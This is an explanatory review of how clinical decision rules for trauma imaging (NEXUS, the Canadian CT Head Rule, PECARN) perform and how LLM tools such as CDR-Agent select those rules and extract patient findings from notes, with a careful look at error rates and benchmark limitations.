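# Safety and reliability of large language models as decision support in emergency and trauma care

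## Clinical decision rules in trauma care and how their errors are counted

Researchers are testing large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, as clinical decision support in emergency and trauma care. Clinical decision support is software that advises a clinician about a particular patient while the clinician keeps the decision. One such decision is whether an injured patient needs a scan. Emergency doctors already have short, validated checklists for this, known as clinical decision rules. An LLM tool can pick the rule that fits the patient, extract the findings from the clinical note, apply the rule and recommend a scan or none. An account of the tool's safety has to start with the error rates of the rules themselves, because they produce errors even when a doctor applies them perfectly.

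### How a doctor decides on a scan

A doctor who sees a patient after a fall or a car crash asks what happened, examines the patient and estimates the chance of a serious injury. For a head injury, the examination includes the Glasgow Coma Scale (GCS), a score of consciousness from 3 to 15, where 15 is fully alert. The doctor can then order computed tomography (CT), an X-ray scan that shows internal injuries but exposes the patient to radiation. The alternatives are to watch the patient for some hours and scan only if their condition gets worse, or to send them home with a list of warning signs.

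Most of these patients have no serious injury. Among adults with mild head injury, about 16% have a lesion inside the skull that CT can show and fewer than 1% need neurosurgery, according to Salgado, Saver and colleagues (2026), in *Biomarkers and clinical rules for the management of mild traumatic brain injury*. Among alert, stable trauma patients at risk of neck injury, 0.9% have a neck fracture, according to Stiell, Grimshaw and colleagues (2007), in *A matched-pair cluster design study protocol to evaluate implementation*.

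Missing one of those few can be catastrophic. A patient with a slow bleed inside the skull may talk normally in the emergency department and deteriorate at home, and an unstable neck fracture can damage the spinal cord. Fear of missing such injuries leads doctors to order many scans. In the United States, more than 650,000 children a year come to emergency departments with blunt head trauma and about half get a head CT, yet fewer than 10% of those scanned have a brain injury on the images. *Validation of Prediction Rules for Computed Tomography Use in Children* (Ugalde, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2022) gives these figures and estimates the radiation risk to be as high as one solid cancer for every 960 head scans in children and one for every 485 abdominal scans. Applying the head-scan estimate to every child overstates the risk, but on that basis the scans that find no brain injury in a single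 year would eventually cause about 300 cancers. Unnecessary scans also cost money and lengthen stays in departments that are often full.

So the doctor is weighing a rare, immediate and sometimes fatal harm to one patient against a small, delayed harm to very many, and decision rules set the balance between them in advance.

### Three rules, item by item

A decision rule combines a few findings from the history, the examination or simple tests. The three rules below can only rule an injury out, not confirm it. If every finding on the list is absent, the doctor can safely skip the scan. A patient with any of the findings may well be uninjured, but the rule cannot exclude the injury.

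Under the NEXUS criteria, named after the National Emergency X-Radiography Utilization Study, a doctor can clear the neck without imaging when the patient has none of these: tenderness along the midline of the neck, a focal neurologic deficit (such as weakness or numbness in one limb), reduced alertness, intoxication, or a painful injury elsewhere that could distract from neck pain. The last three make the examination unreliable. For example, a drunk patient with a broken leg may not notice that the neck hurts. The Hospitalist reported that the study enrolled patients with blunt trauma from 1 to 101 years old, so the criteria have no age limit but do not cover stab or gunshot wounds.

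The Canadian CT Head Rule is for adults with minor head injury, and it has a condition of entry that is easy to forget. The patient must have lost consciousness, lost memory of the event or been disoriented, and must have a GCS of 13 to 15. For such patients the rule calls for CT if any one of seven findings is present. Five mark a high risk of needing neurosurgery:

- a GCS below 15 two hours after the injury
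- a suspected open or depressed skull fracture
- any sign of a fracture at the base of the skull, such as "raccoon" eyes or spinal fluid leaking from the ear or nose
- two or more episodes of vomiting
- age 65 or over

Two more factors mark a medium risk of a brain injury that shows on CT: amnesia for 30 minutes or more before the impact, and a dangerous mechanism. A dangerous mechanism means a pedestrian struck by a motor vehicle, an occupant thrown out of one, or a fall from at least 3 feet or five stairs. The rule does not apply to patients under 16, to those on warfarin or with a bleeding disorder, or to those with an obvious open skull fracture. *A prospective cluster-randomized trial to implement the Canadian CT Head Rule* (Stiell, Clement and colleagues, 2010) also excluded patients with a penetrating skull injury, a focal deficit, a seizure before arrival or an injury more than 24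 hours old. MDCalc, a website of medical calculators that many doctors use at the bedside, excludes patients on any anticoagulant or antiplatelet drug, not only warfarin.

These exclusions cover both high-risk and low-risk patients. The rule doesn't apply to a patient on warfarin because the risk of bleeding is too high to dismiss with a checklist. It also excludes a 70-year-old who bumped his head without losing consciousness or memory, because his risk is generally too low, but a careless user who goes straight to the age item will order an unnecessary scan.

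The third rule, from the Pediatric Emergency Care Applied Research Network (PECARN), has one version for children under two and another for those two and older. It also has a middle tier, which *An update on paediatric traumatic brain injury in the emergency department* (Alsuwais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) describes along with the rule's items.

| Advice | Under two years | Two years and over |
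|---|---|---|
| Scan, if any is present | GCS of 14 or other signs of altered mental status; a skull fracture the doctor can feel, or swelling that makes it hard to tell | GCS of 14 or other signs of altered mental status; signs of a fracture at the base of the skull |
| Scan or observe, if any is present | Scalp haematoma anywhere but the forehead; loss of consciousness for 5 seconds or more; severe mechanism; child not acting normally according to the parent | Any loss of consciousness; vomiting; severe headache; severe mechanism |
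| No scan | None of the above | None of the above |

A severe mechanism is a vehicle crash with ejection, rollover or the death of another passenger; a pedestrian or unhelmeted cyclist struck by a motor vehicle; a blow from a high-impact object; or a fall of more than 3 feet in the younger group or more than 5 feet in the older group. PECARN excludes children with a GCS below 14, penetrating trauma, a bleeding disorder, a brain tumour, a shunt draining fluid from the brain, or a neurological disorder that confounds the examination. It also excludes injuries more than 24 hours old, cases in which the doctor strongly suspects abuse, and trivial injuries, such as when a toddler walks into a wall and has at most a graze or cut on the scalp.

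### The measures, and a worked example

Four measures describe how a rule or tool performs. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the injury who are flagged, and specificity is the share of patients without the injury who are not flagged. These two measures group patients by whether they have the injury, while the predictive values group them by the advice given. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the injury, and negative predictive value is the share of patients told "no scan" who do not have it.

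Suppose a rule with 99% sensitivity and 50% specificity is applied to 1,000 patients, of whom 10 (1%) have the injury and 990 do not.

| | Injured (10) | Not injured (990) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule advises a scan | 9.9 | 495 |
| Rule advises no scan | 0.1 | 495 |

For every 1,000 people, the rule selects about 505 for a scan to find ten injuries, a positive predictive value of 2%. It clears the other 495 and misses one injury in every 10,000 people, so its negative predictive value is 495 divided by 495.1, or 99.98%.

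That last figure looks superb, but the rarity of the injury supplies most of it. Replace the rule with a coin toss, which has 50% sensitivity and 50% specificity. The coin misses five of the ten injured patients and clears 495 of the others, so its negative predictive value is 495 out of 500, or 99%. Sending everybody home without looking at them also scores 99%. In general, with *p* for the share of patients injured,

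negative predictive value = specificity × (1 − *p*) / [specificity × (1 − *p*) + (1 − sensitivity) × *p*]

and when *p* is tiny the second term in the bottom line almost vanishes, whatever the sensitivity. If 20% of the patients were injured, a rule with 80% sensitivity and 50% specificity would have a negative predictive value of 91%. At 1% injured the same rule reaches 99.6%, while still missing one injury in five. A study that reports a high negative predictive value for a rare injury has therefore shown very little until it also reports the sensitivity, with the number of injured patients behind it.

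The same misses can look frequent or negligible depending on the denominator. Hoffman and colleagues (2000), in *Validity of a set of clinical criteria to rule out injury*, tested NEXUS at 21 US centres on 34,069 patients who had neck X-rays. The criteria missed 8 of the 818 patients with a neck injury, which is 1 in 102 of the injured, 1 in 539 of the 4,309 patients whom the criteria would have cleared, and 1 in 4,259 of everyone in the study. Using the last rate, Kirchner, in *Tips from Other Journals*, calculated that a full-time emergency doctor who orders 32 neck X-ray examinations a year might meet one such miss in 125 years of practice. The arithmetic is right, but a software tool that advises on a million patients would handle far more cases than one doctor would in 125 years, so it could miss many injuries at the same rate.

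### What the rules have achieved

The NEXUS study found that its criteria had a sensitivity of 99.0% and a specificity of 12.9%, so they would have spared only about one patient in eight an X-ray. Later estimates of sensitivity are lower. *Evaluation of the safety of C-spine clearance by paramedics* describes a retrospective check against a Canadian database of 8,924 patients, in which the criteria missed 10 of 148 clinically important injuries, a sensitivity of 93%. *An overview of systematic reviews investigating clinical features for diagnosing neck pain* gives a pooled estimate of 90% for emergency settings, compared with 99% for the Canadian C-Spine Rule, a rival checklist. Canadian clinicians also found two of the five NEXUS criteria, intoxication and distracting injury, hard to judge consistently.

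The Canadian CT Head Rule has performed better, at least for the most serious outcome. In four studies tabulated by Salgado and colleagues, it identified every patient who needed neurosurgery. For any lesion inside the skull, its sensitivity ranged from 95% to 100% and its specificity from 28% to 65%. In the 2010 trial by Stiell and colleagues, it also identified all 88 clinically important brain injuries. Sensitivity drops when conditions differ from those of the original work. MDCalc reports a range of 62% to 100% across recent validation attempts, some of which used different methods, and about 70% for clinically important injury in patients who had been drinking, a large group in emergency departments at night.

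PECARN has the strongest recent evidence. Holmes, Kuppermann and colleagues (2024), in *PECARN prediction rules for CT imaging of children*, enrolled 7,542 children with blunt abdominal trauma and 19,999 with minor head trauma at six US emergency departments. Doctors recorded the rule's items before they saw any CT result. The abdominal rule flagged all 145 children whose injury needed acute intervention. The head rule for children under two flagged all 42 with a clinically important brain injury, and the rule for older children flagged 168 of 170 (98.8%). The two it missed stayed in hospital for observation and did not need surgery. These percentages are still uncertain because few of the enrolled children had such injuries. The 95% confidence interval for 42 of 42 extends down to 93.1%, so studies must be this large to show that a rule is safe.

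The abstract gives no specificities, but they can be calculated from the group sizes in *Prediction strategies may reduce inappropriate CT scans for children and youth*, a summary from NICHD, the US institute that funded the work. They are about 52% for children under two, 42% for those two and older, and 47% for abdominal injury. The summary also states that the rule correctly identified "100% of the 2,940" children under two who had no significant brain injury, but about 5,600 children in that age group had none. The 2,940 are the children the rule cleared, so the 100% is a negative predictive value, which a reader could easily mistake for perfect specificity.

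*Comparison of predictive tools for management of paediatric mild TBI* (Wickbom, Thornberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on a cohort of 3,012 children with head injuries at 16 emergency departments in Sweden and Norway. The PECARN rule for children aged two and over had a sensitivity of 74.1% for significant findings on CT, which seems inconsistent with earlier results for the same rule.

Much of the gap arises because the two studies counted different outcomes. The US study counted death, neurosurgery, more than 24 hours on a ventilator, or at least two nights in hospital with continuing symptoms and an injury on CT. The Scandinavian comparison counted significant injuries on the scan, such as a depressed or skull-base fracture or a small bleed, whether or not they needed treatment. PECARN was not designed to find all of these injuries.

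The comparison also applied each version of the rule to all 3,012 children, regardless of age. The version for older children missed 7 of the 27 with significant findings, but 5 of those 7 were under two. It is fairer to judge the rule by using only the version meant for each child's age, in which case PECARN would have missed 2 of the 27, a sensitivity of about 93%.

Because 27 is a small number, the confidence interval around 74.1% is wide, from 53.7% to 88.9%. Only five eligible children aged two or older had PECARN's own outcome, so a single child changes the sensitivity for that outcome by 20 percentage points. Wickbom and colleagues also counted missing findings as absent, which can only lower a rule's sensitivity. The rule with 74.1% sensitivity still had a negative predictive value of 99.6%, as the arithmetic above would predict for an injury found in fewer than 1% of children.

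One of the two remaining misses was a girl of 25 months who fell backward into a wooden bench and had a depressed skull fracture that the examining clinician could feel. She needed surgery. A palpable fracture is an item only in the version of the rule for children under two, and she was one month too old for it. A program that applied the correct version without error would clear her, although a doctor who felt the fracture would very likely scan her anyway.

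PECARN's middle tier also complicates the count of false positives. Studies of accuracy usually treat any PECARN item as a positive result, yet for most positive children the rule offers a choice between scanning and watching. In the Scandinavian cohort, the version for older children required a scan in 5.3% and left the choice open in another 39.1%. The number of scans therefore depends largely on what doctors choose. Savioli, Ceresa and colleagues (2025) found in *Pediatric head trauma algorithm for head CT decision-making in the emergency department* that doctors following PECARN scanned 59 of 1,371 children at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, with a dedicated observation unit for children. Seven had a bleed, one needed surgery, and none of the unscanned children came back with delayed bleeding. A tool that advised a scan after every positive result would lose the reduction in scanning that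 observation allows, but its measured sensitivity and specificity would stay the same.

### How often doctors use the rules

A decision rule helps only if the doctor remembers it. *Awareness and use of five imaging decision rules for musculoskeletal injuries* (Kharel, Zadro and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 39 studies from 15 countries. A median of 42% of clinicians had heard of the Canadian CT Head Rule, and 28% reported using it always or most of the time. Among emergency physicians, the figures were 60% and 32%. Awareness ranged from 86% in Canada to 31% in the United States, based on one survey in each country.

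Estimates of how often clinicians use the NEXUS criteria vary widely with the method of measurement. In the only survey, 7% of clinicians reported using them regularly, but in audits of clinical notes, a median of 77% of patients had recorded findings that suggested their use. The audit figure probably overstates use, since a doctor may write "no midline tenderness" out of habit, without thinking of the rule. Still, these audits are encouraging for software that works from notes, because they show that the findings the rule requires are often recorded.

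Decision rules are hard to use partly because there are so many. *CDR-Agent* (Xiang, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 700 across the medical specialties, each for a particular condition, organ system and kind of patient. A doctor under time pressure has to remember that a rule exists and what it contains. Similar rules are also easy to confuse. A fall counts as dangerous at 3 feet for an adult under the Canadian rule, but under PECARN the threshold is above 3 feet for a baby and above 5 feet for a schoolchild. One episode of vomiting counts for a six-year-old under PECARN, while the Canadian rule requires two for an adult. Loss of consciousness is a warning sign in PECARN, but in the Canadian rule it is one of the criteria for applying the rule at all.

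Doctors still make errors when they have the checklist in front of them. In the 2010 Canadian trial, doctors at the intervention hospitals had to tick off the rule's criteria or give a reason for overriding them before a head CT could go ahead, yet they interpreted the rule correctly in only 82.5% of cases. An appendix to the trial, *Physician Interpretation Errors of the Canadian CT Head Rule* (Stiell, Clement and Grimshaw, 2010), breaks down the errors for 909 patients. Dangerous mechanism was the criterion they most often got wrong. Doctors recorded one that was not there in 71 patients and overlooked a real one in 27. They also missed a low GCS at two hours in 29 patients, which is more worrying than recording a criterion that is absent. *Effectiveness of implementation strategies for increasing clinicians' use*, a systematic review, lists this trial and a second randomised trial of reminders,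 neither of which reduced the use of head CT. Stiell and colleagues were unsure why their trial did not, though doctors in it ordered 141 scans against the rule's advice.

### The chain an LLM tool has to get right

Software could plausibly help doctors recall clinical decision rules and apply them consistently, which they find hard. CDR-Agent, a system built by Xiang and colleagues, selects the rules that fit the note, extracts the findings each rule needs, and runs the rule as ordinary computer code. Counting the advice and the clinician's response, the process has five steps.

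The tool must choose the right rule, which includes noticing when no rule applies, as with the 70-year-old who never lost consciousness. It must extract the findings from free text, which may not contain them. *Factors Associated with Overutilization of Computed Tomography of the Cervical Spine* abandoned its chart-based analysis of the Canadian C-Spine Rule because doctors had not recorded enough of the findings the rule requires. The tool must then apply the rule with the correct thresholds and turn the result into advice, keeping "observe" as an option where the rule has one. Finally, a clinician has to check that advice and catch the cases where the tool or the rule is wrong.

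Errors early in the chain reduce the rule's sensitivity in practice. Suppose a tool applies the rule from the worked example, which has 99% sensitivity, but overlooks the deciding finding in 5% of the injured patients whom the rule would have flagged. Among 10,000 patients, 100 of them injured, missed injuries rise from one to about six. If specificity stays the same, the negative predictive value falls from 99.98% to 99.88%.

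## Choosing which decision rule applies to a patient

A decision rule's published accuracy holds only for patients like those in the studies behind it, so a tool must first choose the right rule. A cyclist hit by a car may need separate rules for the head, neck and abdomen, while a man who walked into a door may need none. Xiang and colleagues present CDR-Agent as the first automated system to make this choice in emergency care. It holds 15 trauma rules and chooses among them without an LLM, though an LLM reads the patient's note in a later step.

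### Matching a note to a rule by similarity

CDR-Agent compares the clinical note with a written description of each rule. It converts every text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that a trained model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If each list is an arrow in a space of many dimensions, the similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

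cosine similarity of *a* and *b* = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of *a* × length of *b*)

The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, one for how much a text concerns the head and one for the neck. A note at (4, 3) would have a similarity of 0.8 with a head rule at (1, 0) and 0.6 with a neck rule at (0, 1). Real embeddings have far more numbers, none with such a clear meaning.

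The program now has 15 scores and must decide how many are high enough. Always taking the top three would be wrong for most patients, and a fixed threshold works badly because scores run higher for some notes than for others. CDR-Agent therefore fits a normal distribution to the 15 scores for each note and selects the outliers, the rules with abnormally high scores at the 5% level. For a one-sided test, that means scores at least 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. If there is no outlier, the program concludes that no rule applies. (The published formula has its inequality reversed and would select the most ordinary scores, but the text makes the intention clear.)

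This kind of similarity measures whether a note and a rule cover the same topic, not whether the patient is eligible for the rule. A note about a man with a head injury who takes warfarin probably closely resembles the description of the Canadian CT Head Rule, even though the rule excludes him. CDR-Agent checks exclusions only after an LLM has extracted the findings from the note. It can then drop a PECARN rule because the patient is an adult, but it cannot add the adult rule that it failed to select earlier.

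### Results on synthetic and real notes

Xiang and colleagues built two datasets to test the system. For the synthetic one, they took the records of 400 children from PECARN's research tables, half from the head-injury data and half from the abdominal. They turned each child's findings into template sentences, which OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrote as a clinical note. Each note is about 98 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), has exactly one correct rule and contains every finding that rule needs.

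The other dataset, CDR-Bench, is much harder. It began with 50 trauma-related notes from each of three public collections: MIMIC-IV (hospital records), MedQA (medical exam questions) and Augmented Clinical Notes. After the team removed notes with too little information, 144 remained. Four emergency clinicians labelled them, two to a note, and the pairs agreed 80% of the time on average. A more senior clinician settled disagreements. No rule applied to 36.8% of the notes, and the rest had an average of 2.83 applicable rules.

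For comparison, the team gave GPT-4o the note and all 15 rules in one prompt and asked for the final recommendations. Exact match is the share of notes where the selected rules are the same as the labelled ones. F1 combines precision (the share of selected rules that are correct) and recall (the share of correct rules that are selected) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| | CDR-Agent | Plain GPT-4o prompt |
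|---|---|---|
| Synthetic notes, exact match | 0.983 | 0.420 |
| Synthetic notes, F1 | 0.994 | 0.735 |
| CDR-Bench, exact match | 0.513 | 0.426 |
| CDR-Bench, F1 | 0.592 | 0.608 |

The result on synthetic notes is weak evidence of skill at choosing a rule. The right answer is always a PECARN rule for either the head or the abdomen, and the notes consist of the findings those rules list, so a keyword search for "abdomen" might do nearly as well.

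On CDR-Bench, CDR-Agent chose the right set of rules for about 74 of the 144 notes, against about 61 for the plain prompt. With so few notes, each success rate has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, so the lead could be due to chance, and the plain prompt had slightly higher F1 scores. The scoring was also generous, because an answer counted as right if it matched any one clinician's labels, even if another clinician disagreed. And because "no applicable rule" was a valid answer, a program that never selected any rule would have scored at least 36.8%.

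The comparison also does not show how well an LLM can choose rules when that is its only task, because GPT-4o had to select the rules, read the note and work out the advice in one response. CDR-Agent was faster, taking 1.16 seconds for the whole process against 8.70 for GPT-4o, but a few seconds matter little in a decision that may otherwise involve hours of observation.

Xiang and colleagues calculated the sensitivity and specificity of the system's advice using only correctly selected rules, so a patient does not count as a miss if the system failed to select the rule that applied to them.

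### How applicable rules hide each other

The outlier test may explain part of the gap between the two datasets. Xiang and colleagues checked that the scores of irrelevant rules follow a normal distribution, but the program fits its distribution to all 15 scores. The scores of applicable rules therefore raise the mean and widen the spread that the program uses to test them.

An illustration with invented scores shows the effect. Suppose *k* of *N* rules apply and share one high score, while the rest share a score that is lower by *d*. The mean is then *kd/N* above the low score, and the standard deviation is *d*√(*k*(*N* − *k*))/*N*. Each high score lies (*N* − *k*)*d/N* above the mean, and dividing by the standard deviation leaves √((*N* − *k*)/*k*). For 15 rules:

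| Applicable rules | Standard deviations above the mean | Selected at a cut of 1.645? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.74 | Yes |
| 2 | 2.55 | Yes |
| 3 | 2.00 | Yes |
| 4 | 1.66 | Yes |
| 5 | 1.41 | No |

The program finds all four rules when four apply. When five apply, it finds none of them and reports that the patient needs no rule. The gap *d* has cancelled out, so even a perfect embedding model would not help. (Many programs divide by *N* − 1 when they compute a standard deviation. That lowers the figure for four rules to 1.60, and they vanish too.)

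Five applicable rules is well above the average in CDR-Bench, but the same problem can occur with only two if their scores are unequal. Suppose a note describes a head injury at length and mentions neck pain in one line, and the neck rule's score exceeds those of the 13 irrelevant rules by half as much as the head rule's score does. The head rule is then 3.3 standard deviations above the mean and the neck rule only 1.5, so the program selects only the head rule.

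The opposite error, selecting a rule when none applies, is likely. All 15 scores are then ordinary, but each still has about a 5% chance of exceeding the cutoff. If the scores are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. About 53 notes in CDR-Bench have no applicable rule, so this error alone could explain about 28 of the roughly 70 notes that CDR-Agent got wrong. The synthetic notes avoid the problem because each has one matching rule, whose score widens the spread so much that the other scores rarely exceed the cutoff by chance.

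With a larger library, the test would miss fewer applicable rules but select more rules by chance. With equal scores, it can find applicable rules as long as they make up no more than 27% of the library, a share they would rarely exceed in a library of hundreds. With 700 rules, the test would select about 35 by chance for a patient who needed none.

Xiang and colleagues added synonyms and abbreviations to the rule descriptions, such as "fx distal radius" for a wrist fracture, which raised exact match on CDR-Bench by 4% and F1 by 2%. They also scored many randomly shortened versions of each note to better estimate the score distribution. Scoring more versions generally raised F1 on a held-out fifth of the notes. This may help with long, rambling notes, but it does not stop one rule from masking another, because masking depends on the proportion of high scores, not the total number of scores.

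### What a wrong choice does to the patient

Exact match counts every mistake the same, but some are much more dangerous than others.

The worst error is probably using a rule to clear a patient it was never meant for. Suppose a woman of 60 who takes warfarin falls, blacks out for a few seconds and arrives fully alert, with none of the seven findings on the Canadian CT Head Rule. A program that does not apply the rule's exclusion for patients on anticoagulants will advise no scan, and the advice will look as reliable as it does for patients the rule covers. But the rule's high sensitivity comes from studies that left out patients like her. Using the PECARN version for the wrong age group causes similar errors, as it did in the Scandinavian cohort.

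When a tool leaves out an injured region, the error is harder for a doctor to notice than a bad recommendation, especially if the rest of the tool's advice is correct. For example, if a driver has a headache and a tender neck after a crash, the tool might select only the head rule. Its advice that the driver needs no head CT may be correct, but it gives no advice about the neck.

Using a rule on a patient whom no rule covers mostly leads to unnecessary scans, as with the 70-year-old who only bumped his head. Even among patients the Canadian rule covers, only about 10% of those it flags have an injury inside the skull, according to *Evaluation of ChatGPT-5 for CT Imaging*. The share should be lower still among people whose injuries are too slight for the rule.

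If the tool wrongly reports that no rule applies, the doctor is no worse off than without the tool, unless they take the result as reassurance. A safety evaluation should therefore count missed rules separately from rules the tool wrongly selects. F1 combines both kinds of error into one score, and Xiang and colleagues do not report precision and recall separately.

### How well LLMs choose medical calculators

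Most research on this problem concerns medical calculators, a broader group that includes decision rules as well as formulas for things such as kidney function and stroke risk. The best-known benchmark, MedCalc-Bench, covers 55 calculators but does not test whether a model can choose the right one, because each question states which one to use.

High scores on MedCalc-Bench can mislead. Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, reached 86.7% by having one model write each calculator as code and a smaller one extract the values. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, raised a mid-range model's score from 52% to 82% just by putting the formula in the prompt, and estimated that GPT-5.2-Thinking could reach 95% to 97%. Krohn-Grimberghe concludes that the benchmark mostly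 measures memory for formulas and arithmetic, and recommends testing whether models choose suitable calculators and extract the right values.

Good models are fairly accurate at choosing a calculator when the question does not name one but only one is correct. In *AgentMD*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a library of 2,164 calculators from research abstracts and wrote 350 exam-style questions to test it. A search model shortlists ten calculators by similarity, and an LLM picks one. GPT-4 chose correctly 82.3% of the time, compared with 72.3% for taking the top search result without an LLM. The weaker GPT-3.5 did worse than search alone, at 66.3%.

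*MeNTi* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2024) provides stronger evidence against relying on similarity alone. Physicians chose the right calculator for each of 100 real cases from a set of 44. GPT-4o's choice matched theirs in 86% of cases, compared with 39% for the best of three similarity methods. When the full system used PULSE, a medical model, instead of GPT-4o, it scored 81%. This fell to 37% without the last step, in which the model reads the shortlisted descriptions and chooses one. CDR-Agent lacks this step, which suggests that its design gives up accuracy for speed, although the 39% does not apply to it directly because it uses a different embedding model and has only 15 rules to choose from.

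Calculator selection is less accurate when several calculators apply. In *MedCalc-Pro*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested their own system with six models on 77 calculators. With the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, F1 for selection was 99.6% when the request named a single calculator and 60.0% when it described a clinical goal that needed several. The other five models scored between 50% and 58% on the harder task. Another system, MeNTi, scored 29% to 35% with the same six models.

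In the cases with several calculators, Zhao and colleagues also found far more errors in choosing calculators than in the values entered. There were 321 failures to retrieve the right calculator, 460 wrong selections and 102 surplus ones, against 237 errors in the values. These counts are rough, since the accompanying text describes a manual review of only 50 cases. The F1 scores may also be somewhat too low. The team built most of the multi-calculator cases by merging existing labels for the same patient, so choosing a suitable calculator that nobody had labelled would count as a mistake.

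*MedMCP-Calc* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is closer to hospital work. Its 118 scenarios give the model a vague request and a database of patient records to search. Claude Opus 4.5 identified 66.7% of the required calculators and GPT-5 59.8%, while many other models scored around 30%, including MedGemma, which Google built for medicine. This measure does not penalise surplus selections, so a model could improve its score by choosing more calculators. A model could also lose marks for a reasonable choice, because GPT-5 drafted the reference sequences of calculators, which people then reviewed, and a clinician might prefer a different sequence. A small model with 4 billion parameters improved from 20% to 57% after the team trained it to plan and use tools on similar scenarios.

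| Test | Choices | Correct answer | Method | Selection result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic notes, Xiang and colleagues | 15 | One rule | Similarity only | 98.3% exact match |
| Exam-style questions, Jin and colleagues | 2,164 | One calculator | Search, then GPT-4 | 82.3% correct |
| Real cases, Zhu, Wei and colleagues | 44 | One calculator | GPT-4o | 86% correct |
| CDR-Bench, Xiang and colleagues | 15 | None, one or several rules | Similarity only | 51.3% exact match, F1 59.2% |
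| Goal-based requests, Zhao and colleagues | 77 | Several calculators | Search, then gpt-oss-120b | F1 60.0% |
| Vague requests, Zhu, Huang and colleagues | Over 1,000 | Usually several calculators | Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.7% of required calculators found |

The measures differ too much to rank the systems, but systems consistently score above 80% when each case has one correct answer, and between about 50% and 67% when they must also work out how many tools are needed. Trauma patients are often cases of the second, harder kind. Newer models are now available and may well do better, but scores rose from 60% to nearly 100% when the request named the calculator, which suggests that much of the difficulty comes from how little the request specifies.

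Only Jin and colleagues had physicians check eligibility on real emergency notes. They ran AgentMD with 16 common calculators on 698 notes from Yale, and physicians reviewed the five highest-risk patients for each calculator. The physicians rated 80.6% of these 80 patient-calculator pairs as eligible, 10.6% as ineligible, and the rest as in between. The review could not measure how often AgentMD failed to apply a calculator to a patient who needed it, because the physicians saw only patients it had selected.

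Trauma rules may allow a simpler safeguard because many of their entry conditions are short and explicit, such as age, GCS, time since the injury and use of blood thinners. Ordinary code could check these conditions for all 15 rules, and an LLM could then choose among the rules that remain. None of these studies tested this approach, which would still depend on finding the patient's age, medicines and any loss of consciousness in the note.

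## Extracting examination findings from the clinical note

Once a tool has chosen a rule, it must determine whether each finding in the rule is present. Doctors record most of these findings as free text, so the tool has to turn sentences into values that a program can use, a step called variable extraction. Later steps don't check these values, so code that applies PECARN perfectly can still clear a child who vomited if the extracted data show no vomiting.

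### One note and six questions

Suppose a doctor writes this about a four-year-old boy:

> Fell from top bunk 90 min ago. Cried at once, no LOC. Vomited x1 at home, none since. Mum says "a bit out of it" in car. Denies headache. O/E GCS 15, alert, playing. No haemotympanum or Battle's sign. Boggy swelling L parietal.

"LOC" is loss of consciousness and "O/E" means "on examination". Haemotympanum is blood behind the eardrum and Battle's sign is bruising behind the ear. Both suggest a fracture at the base of the skull. The PECARN version for children aged two and over needs six answers:

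| PECARN item | Words in the note | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Altered mental status | "a bit out of it" in the car, then "alert, playing" | Probably absent |
| Signs of a fracture at the base of the skull | "No haemotympanum or Battle's sign" | Absent |
| Loss of consciousness | "no LOC" | Absent |
| Vomiting | "Vomited x1 at home, none since" | Present |
| Severe headache | "Denies headache" | Absent |
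| Severe mechanism | "Fell from top bunk" | Present if he fell more than 5 feet |

The vomiting puts the boy in the middle tier, where the doctor can either scan him or watch him. The swelling on the side of his head doesn't change his tier, because a scalp haematoma counts only in children under two. A tool that overlooked the vomiting and assumed the bunk was low would advise no scan.

**Negation.** The note mentions unconsciousness, headache and signs of a skull fracture only to rule them out, but a simple keyword search would report all three as present. LLMs can interpret "no LOC" (loss of consciousness) in context, but they can still misread doctors' shorthand. Schipper, Belgers and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Automated Extraction of Clinical Signs and Symptoms*, tested a small model on emergency reports about abdominal pain from a Dutch hospital, where doctors write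 "N+" for nausea and "N−" for no nausea. On the 100 reports the team used to refine its prompts, the model found 67% of the patients with nausea, and 94% when the prompt explained the notation. Telling the model that vomiting is not nausea raised specificity from 85% to 92%, whereas telling it that it was a medical specialist made little difference.

The rule can also contain the negation. Radiopaedia's *PECARN traumatic brain injury algorithm* lists normal findings, such as normal mental status, that together make it safe to skip the scan. *pecarn_head_injury_rule*, a function for the statistics language R, takes abnormal findings as its inputs. "Yes" therefore has opposite meanings in the two, and a programmer who used the questions from the first with the code from the second would reverse the advice.

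Vague wording in a note can make findings hard to extract. A child with altered mental status may be "not quite right", a bit confused or drowsier than usual, according to PECARN's *Not All Kids with AMS After Head Trauma Need a CT*. The mother's "a bit out of it" fits that description, but the doctor later found the boy alert. A parent's report of abnormal behaviour is a separate item on the list for children under two, but not for a four-year-old, so it is unclear how much weight the tool should give the mother's words. Durations are also difficult because the R function takes the length of unconsciousness in seconds, while a note may describe it only as "briefly".

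Schipper and colleagues told both the model and the physicians to answer "no" when the tenderness typical of appendicitis was dubious. That is workable for a statistical model trained on data with the same convention. In a rule that clears patients, treating doubt as absence is the dangerous choice. (What the software should do when the note doesn't mention a finding at all is a separate decision.)

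Some findings change over time. The boy's vomiting counts even though it has stopped. Schipper and colleagues instructed their model to judge nausea by the last status in the report. The same instruction for vomiting would have led the model to mark the boy's as absent, because his note says "none since". Other findings matter at a set time. CATCH, a Canadian rule for children with head injuries that Alsuwais and colleagues describe, calls for a scan if the GCS is below 15 two hours after the injury, so a tool needs to find the right score and when it was recorded.

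Clinicians also keep adding to a note after the initial assessment, so a test on the finished note may include facts that nobody knew when the decision to scan was due. For example, MDCalc's *PECARN Pediatric Head Injury/Trauma Algorithm* advises four to six hours of observation for children whom doctors do not scan. Researchers can include such later facts even when they extract the findings by hand. Cesur, Halici and Kurtoglu (2026), in *Large Language Model Decision Support for Cranial CT in Pediatric Head Trauma*, told ChatGPT to use only information from the initial assessment, yet their list of findings included deterioration during observation. ChatGPT recommended a scan for all 19 children who had deteriorated.

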